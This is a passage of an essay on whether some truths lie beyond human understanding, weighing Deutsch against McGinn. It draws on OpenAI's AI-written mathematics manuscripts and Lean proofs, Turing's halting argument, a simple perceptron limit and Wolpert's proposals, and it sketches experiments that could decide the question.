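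On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Some manuscripts claim answers to famous questions, including a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

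The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs without a Lean version. Liu says a checking program built by Liu's own group found mistakes in each of eleven manuscripts, but that count relies on the program's judgement. Many of the claims were still waiting for expert review in November, so nobody yet knows how many of the 372 groups will survive review.

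Machines do less well when a task has no definite answer to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), AI agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. There were only two cases, and newer systems may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat a machine that excels at proofs as a higher mind in general.

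### Knowing without seeing why

A Lean proof can give people knowledge without understanding on a far larger scale than Appel and Haken's proof did. In September OpenAI announced a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that the equations for fluid flow can break down when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, which he said he had found with Claude. Liu reports that Alpöge released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note instead of an ordinary paper. If the proof is sound, people may know that the hypothesis is true long before anyone can explain why.

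Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites a paper in which Alexander Bastounis and colleagues found discrepancies between OpenAI's argument about fluids and the Lean version of it. A Lean proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the intended claim has been proved, although it still rules out most ordinary mistakes.

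Klainerman also points out that a proof can establish a fact while explaining very little. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois later showed that whether an equation has such a formula depends on the symmetries among its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's argument, while Galois's became the basis of much of modern algebra. In Klainerman's own field, a proof about the stability of black holes runs to well over 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that reveals the essential mechanism. So people were producing proofs they only half understood before machines did, and in Abel's case the understanding came later, from Galois.

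Expert readers have been unable to follow some of the October manuscripts. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Unlike a chimpanzee at a physics lecture, he could tell that the material was badly explained. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished articles.

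One can partly measure how much of the difficulty comes from the writing. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, which people wrote. Proving a repeated piece once and then reusing it can shorten a proof. OpenAI's proofs made 31 per cent of the savings available this way, and mathlib's made 73 per cent. Many of OpenAI's proofs also stated unnecessary intermediate claims. In 40 per cent of them, removing these claims made the whole proof smaller, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. An editor could therefore shorten many of the proofs without changing what they prove. But length in Lean is only a rough guide to how hard an argument is for people, since a short proof may depend on an idea that nobody finds natural.

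Other people have started to look for the ideas. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) goes through 38 of the groups of results and extracts lemmas and methods that might be useful elsewhere. Xie also describes using one of them on a problem about the size of electronic circuits, but leaves open whether the extracted arguments are correct. Still, someone who can take a method from one proof and apply it to a different problem understands at least part of the proof.

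This evidence favours Deutsch only a little, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learned from what people have written. They use our definitions and notation, so we should expect to understand their proofs eventually. AlphaZero did not learn from people, which makes it a better stand-in for an alien mind, but it only plays board games. Nobody has built a machine that developed its own science without learning from ours, which would be a much better test.

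### Too long or beyond us

People may fail to understand something because they lack the time or memory, or because they lack the right kind of mind. Deutsch allows for the first cause but denies the second, so any test between his view and McGinn's has to distinguish the two causes.

Some theorems have no short proof for any mind to read. Suppose a computer could work out, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. It could then find out whether any given program stops by searching all the proofs up to that length for a proof that it does. If it found none, the program would run forever, because a record of a program's steps proves that it stops. But Turing showed that no computer can find this out for every program. So for any limit that a computer can work out from a statement's length, such as a trillion times that length, some theorem has no proof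 within the limit. A mind with more memory than ours might read a proof that we couldn't, but it would be ahead of us only in degree.

For the other kind of limit, consider a learning machine so simple that one can prove what it will never learn, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied in the 1960s. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by the weights *a* and *b*, and answers yes if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. It learns by adjusting *a*, *b* and *t*. Suppose we want it to answer yes when exactly one input is 1:

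- To say no when both inputs are 0, it needs *t* to be at least 0.
- To say yes when only one input is 1, it needs both *a* and *b* to be greater than *t*.
- Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine also says yes when both inputs are 1.

Suppose a machine takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. If its task is to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1, it will always get at least one of the four cases wrong, however long it trains and however fast it runs. But if somebody supplies a third input that is 1 only when both of the others are, the machine can give it a weight of −2, set *a* and *b* to 1 and *t* to 1/2, and get every case right. Vlerick thinks that tools can remove human limits in the same way.

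We can prove what this machine can't learn because we know exactly how it works. With people, we have to judge from how their learning goes. If a theory's length is the only obstacle, they should be able to learn any part of it, and the time they need should grow with the number of parts. Better notation and more helpers should speed them up. If the theory is beyond them, their progress should stop for good at some point, whatever help they get. But it might also stop because the teacher is bad, or because the pupils have lost interest, which is how Deutsch explains adults who never learn to read well.

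Engineers could test whether speed or memory explains why a machine understands the theory and people do not. They could train a copy of the machine that started without the theory, restrict it to about ten bits of new information a second and four items in working memory, roughly what people have, and give it a notebook. If the copy learned the theory and people with the same background, the same notebook and more time did not, a lack of speed or memory would be very unlikely to explain their failure. Matching what the copy and the people knew at the start would be difficult, because training leaves a machine with habits that nobody can fully list.

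### Wolpert's proposals

Wolpert ends his essay by asking how we could find out whether some of reality is beyond anything we can conceive. He suggests six ways. People might build a computer that can do what no Turing machine can, or extend their own minds with brain implants and other devices. They might learn to talk to whales, or to forests if trees communicate. They might come into contact with extraterrestrials, design biological successors through gene editing, or build artificial ones. Wolpert expects successors with far greater mental abilities within 50 to 100 years, and proposes asking them whether some of reality is beyond us.

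If they answered that there was a great deal we could never conceive of, their claim would be our only evidence. We would have some reason to believe them if they kept making successful predictions by methods we couldn't follow, as Nagel's imagined people would have reason to believe an astronomer who predicted eclipses. But the predictions would show only that they knew things we didn't. To find out whether we could learn those things, we would need them to try to teach us.

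A computer more powerful than any Turing machine would refute Deutsch's claim that an ordinary computer could simulate any physical object, which is his main reason for thinking that brains are universal. His conclusion might still be true, because people could use the new machine as they use a calculator, provided they could understand its output.

Wolpert also predicts that AI systems will soon make contracts with one another, written as computer programs, and that people will be unable, even in theory, to predict what such a network will do. He thinks these networks may be intelligences far above our own. But Turing's proof applies to every computer. If no general method can predict the network, the systems in it don't have one either, so our inability to predict it would not place them above us.

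### What each side should expect

The most useful experiment would be a long course of teaching by a mind that had already shown it knew something we didn't. To show they understood the theory, its pupils would have to solve new problems with it, find mistakes that the examiners had planted, and say which conclusions would change if one assumption did. The teacher would also have to show that it could teach, for example by getting the same pupils to understand a different subject of the same length.

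Deutsch and McGinn disagree most clearly about what would happen if the subject were consciousness.

| Test | What Deutsch should expect | What McGinn should expect |
|---|---|---|
| A far more capable mind tries to explain consciousness to us | We understand it, given enough time and help | We never see how the brain produces experience |
| Some people get much more speed and memory | They learn sooner what the rest of us could also learn | They are as puzzled by consciousness as we are |
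| Some people get a new way of forming concepts | They can teach the rest of us whatever they find out | They might explain consciousness but be unable to teach us |
| We meet extraterrestrials who formed their concepts differently | We can learn their science | They might find consciousness easy and be unable to teach us |

If a machine discovered the true theory of consciousness and successfully taught it to people, McGinn would be wrong, because he claims that we can neither find nor understand that theory. It would also count against him if people given only more speed and memory solved the problem themselves, since he thinks more intelligence of the same kind would not help. Fodor and Chomsky could accept either result, because they name no particular mystery.

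If the teaching failed but the handicapped copy of the teacher had succeeded, even on one subject, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever can be understood. He could still ask for more time or a better teacher, and no experiment could force him to give up the view, because failure never strictly proves a limit. For the test to be fair, he would have to say in advance how long people would have to keep failing, and with what help, before he would count it against his view.

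The experiment is harder to do for consciousness than for mathematics, because a machine's explanation of consciousness would not come with a proof that Lean could check. The machine could predict what patients would feel when surgeons stimulated their brains in ways nobody had tried, and the patients could say whether it was right. McGinn could answer that a list of correct predictions is not an explanation, much as a table of perfect chess moves doesn't explain why the moves are good. To meet that objection, the pupils would have to derive the predictions from the theory themselves and explain why particular brain activity gives rise to one experience and not another. If they could do that for cases they had never seen, McGinn would have very little reason left to deny that they understood.
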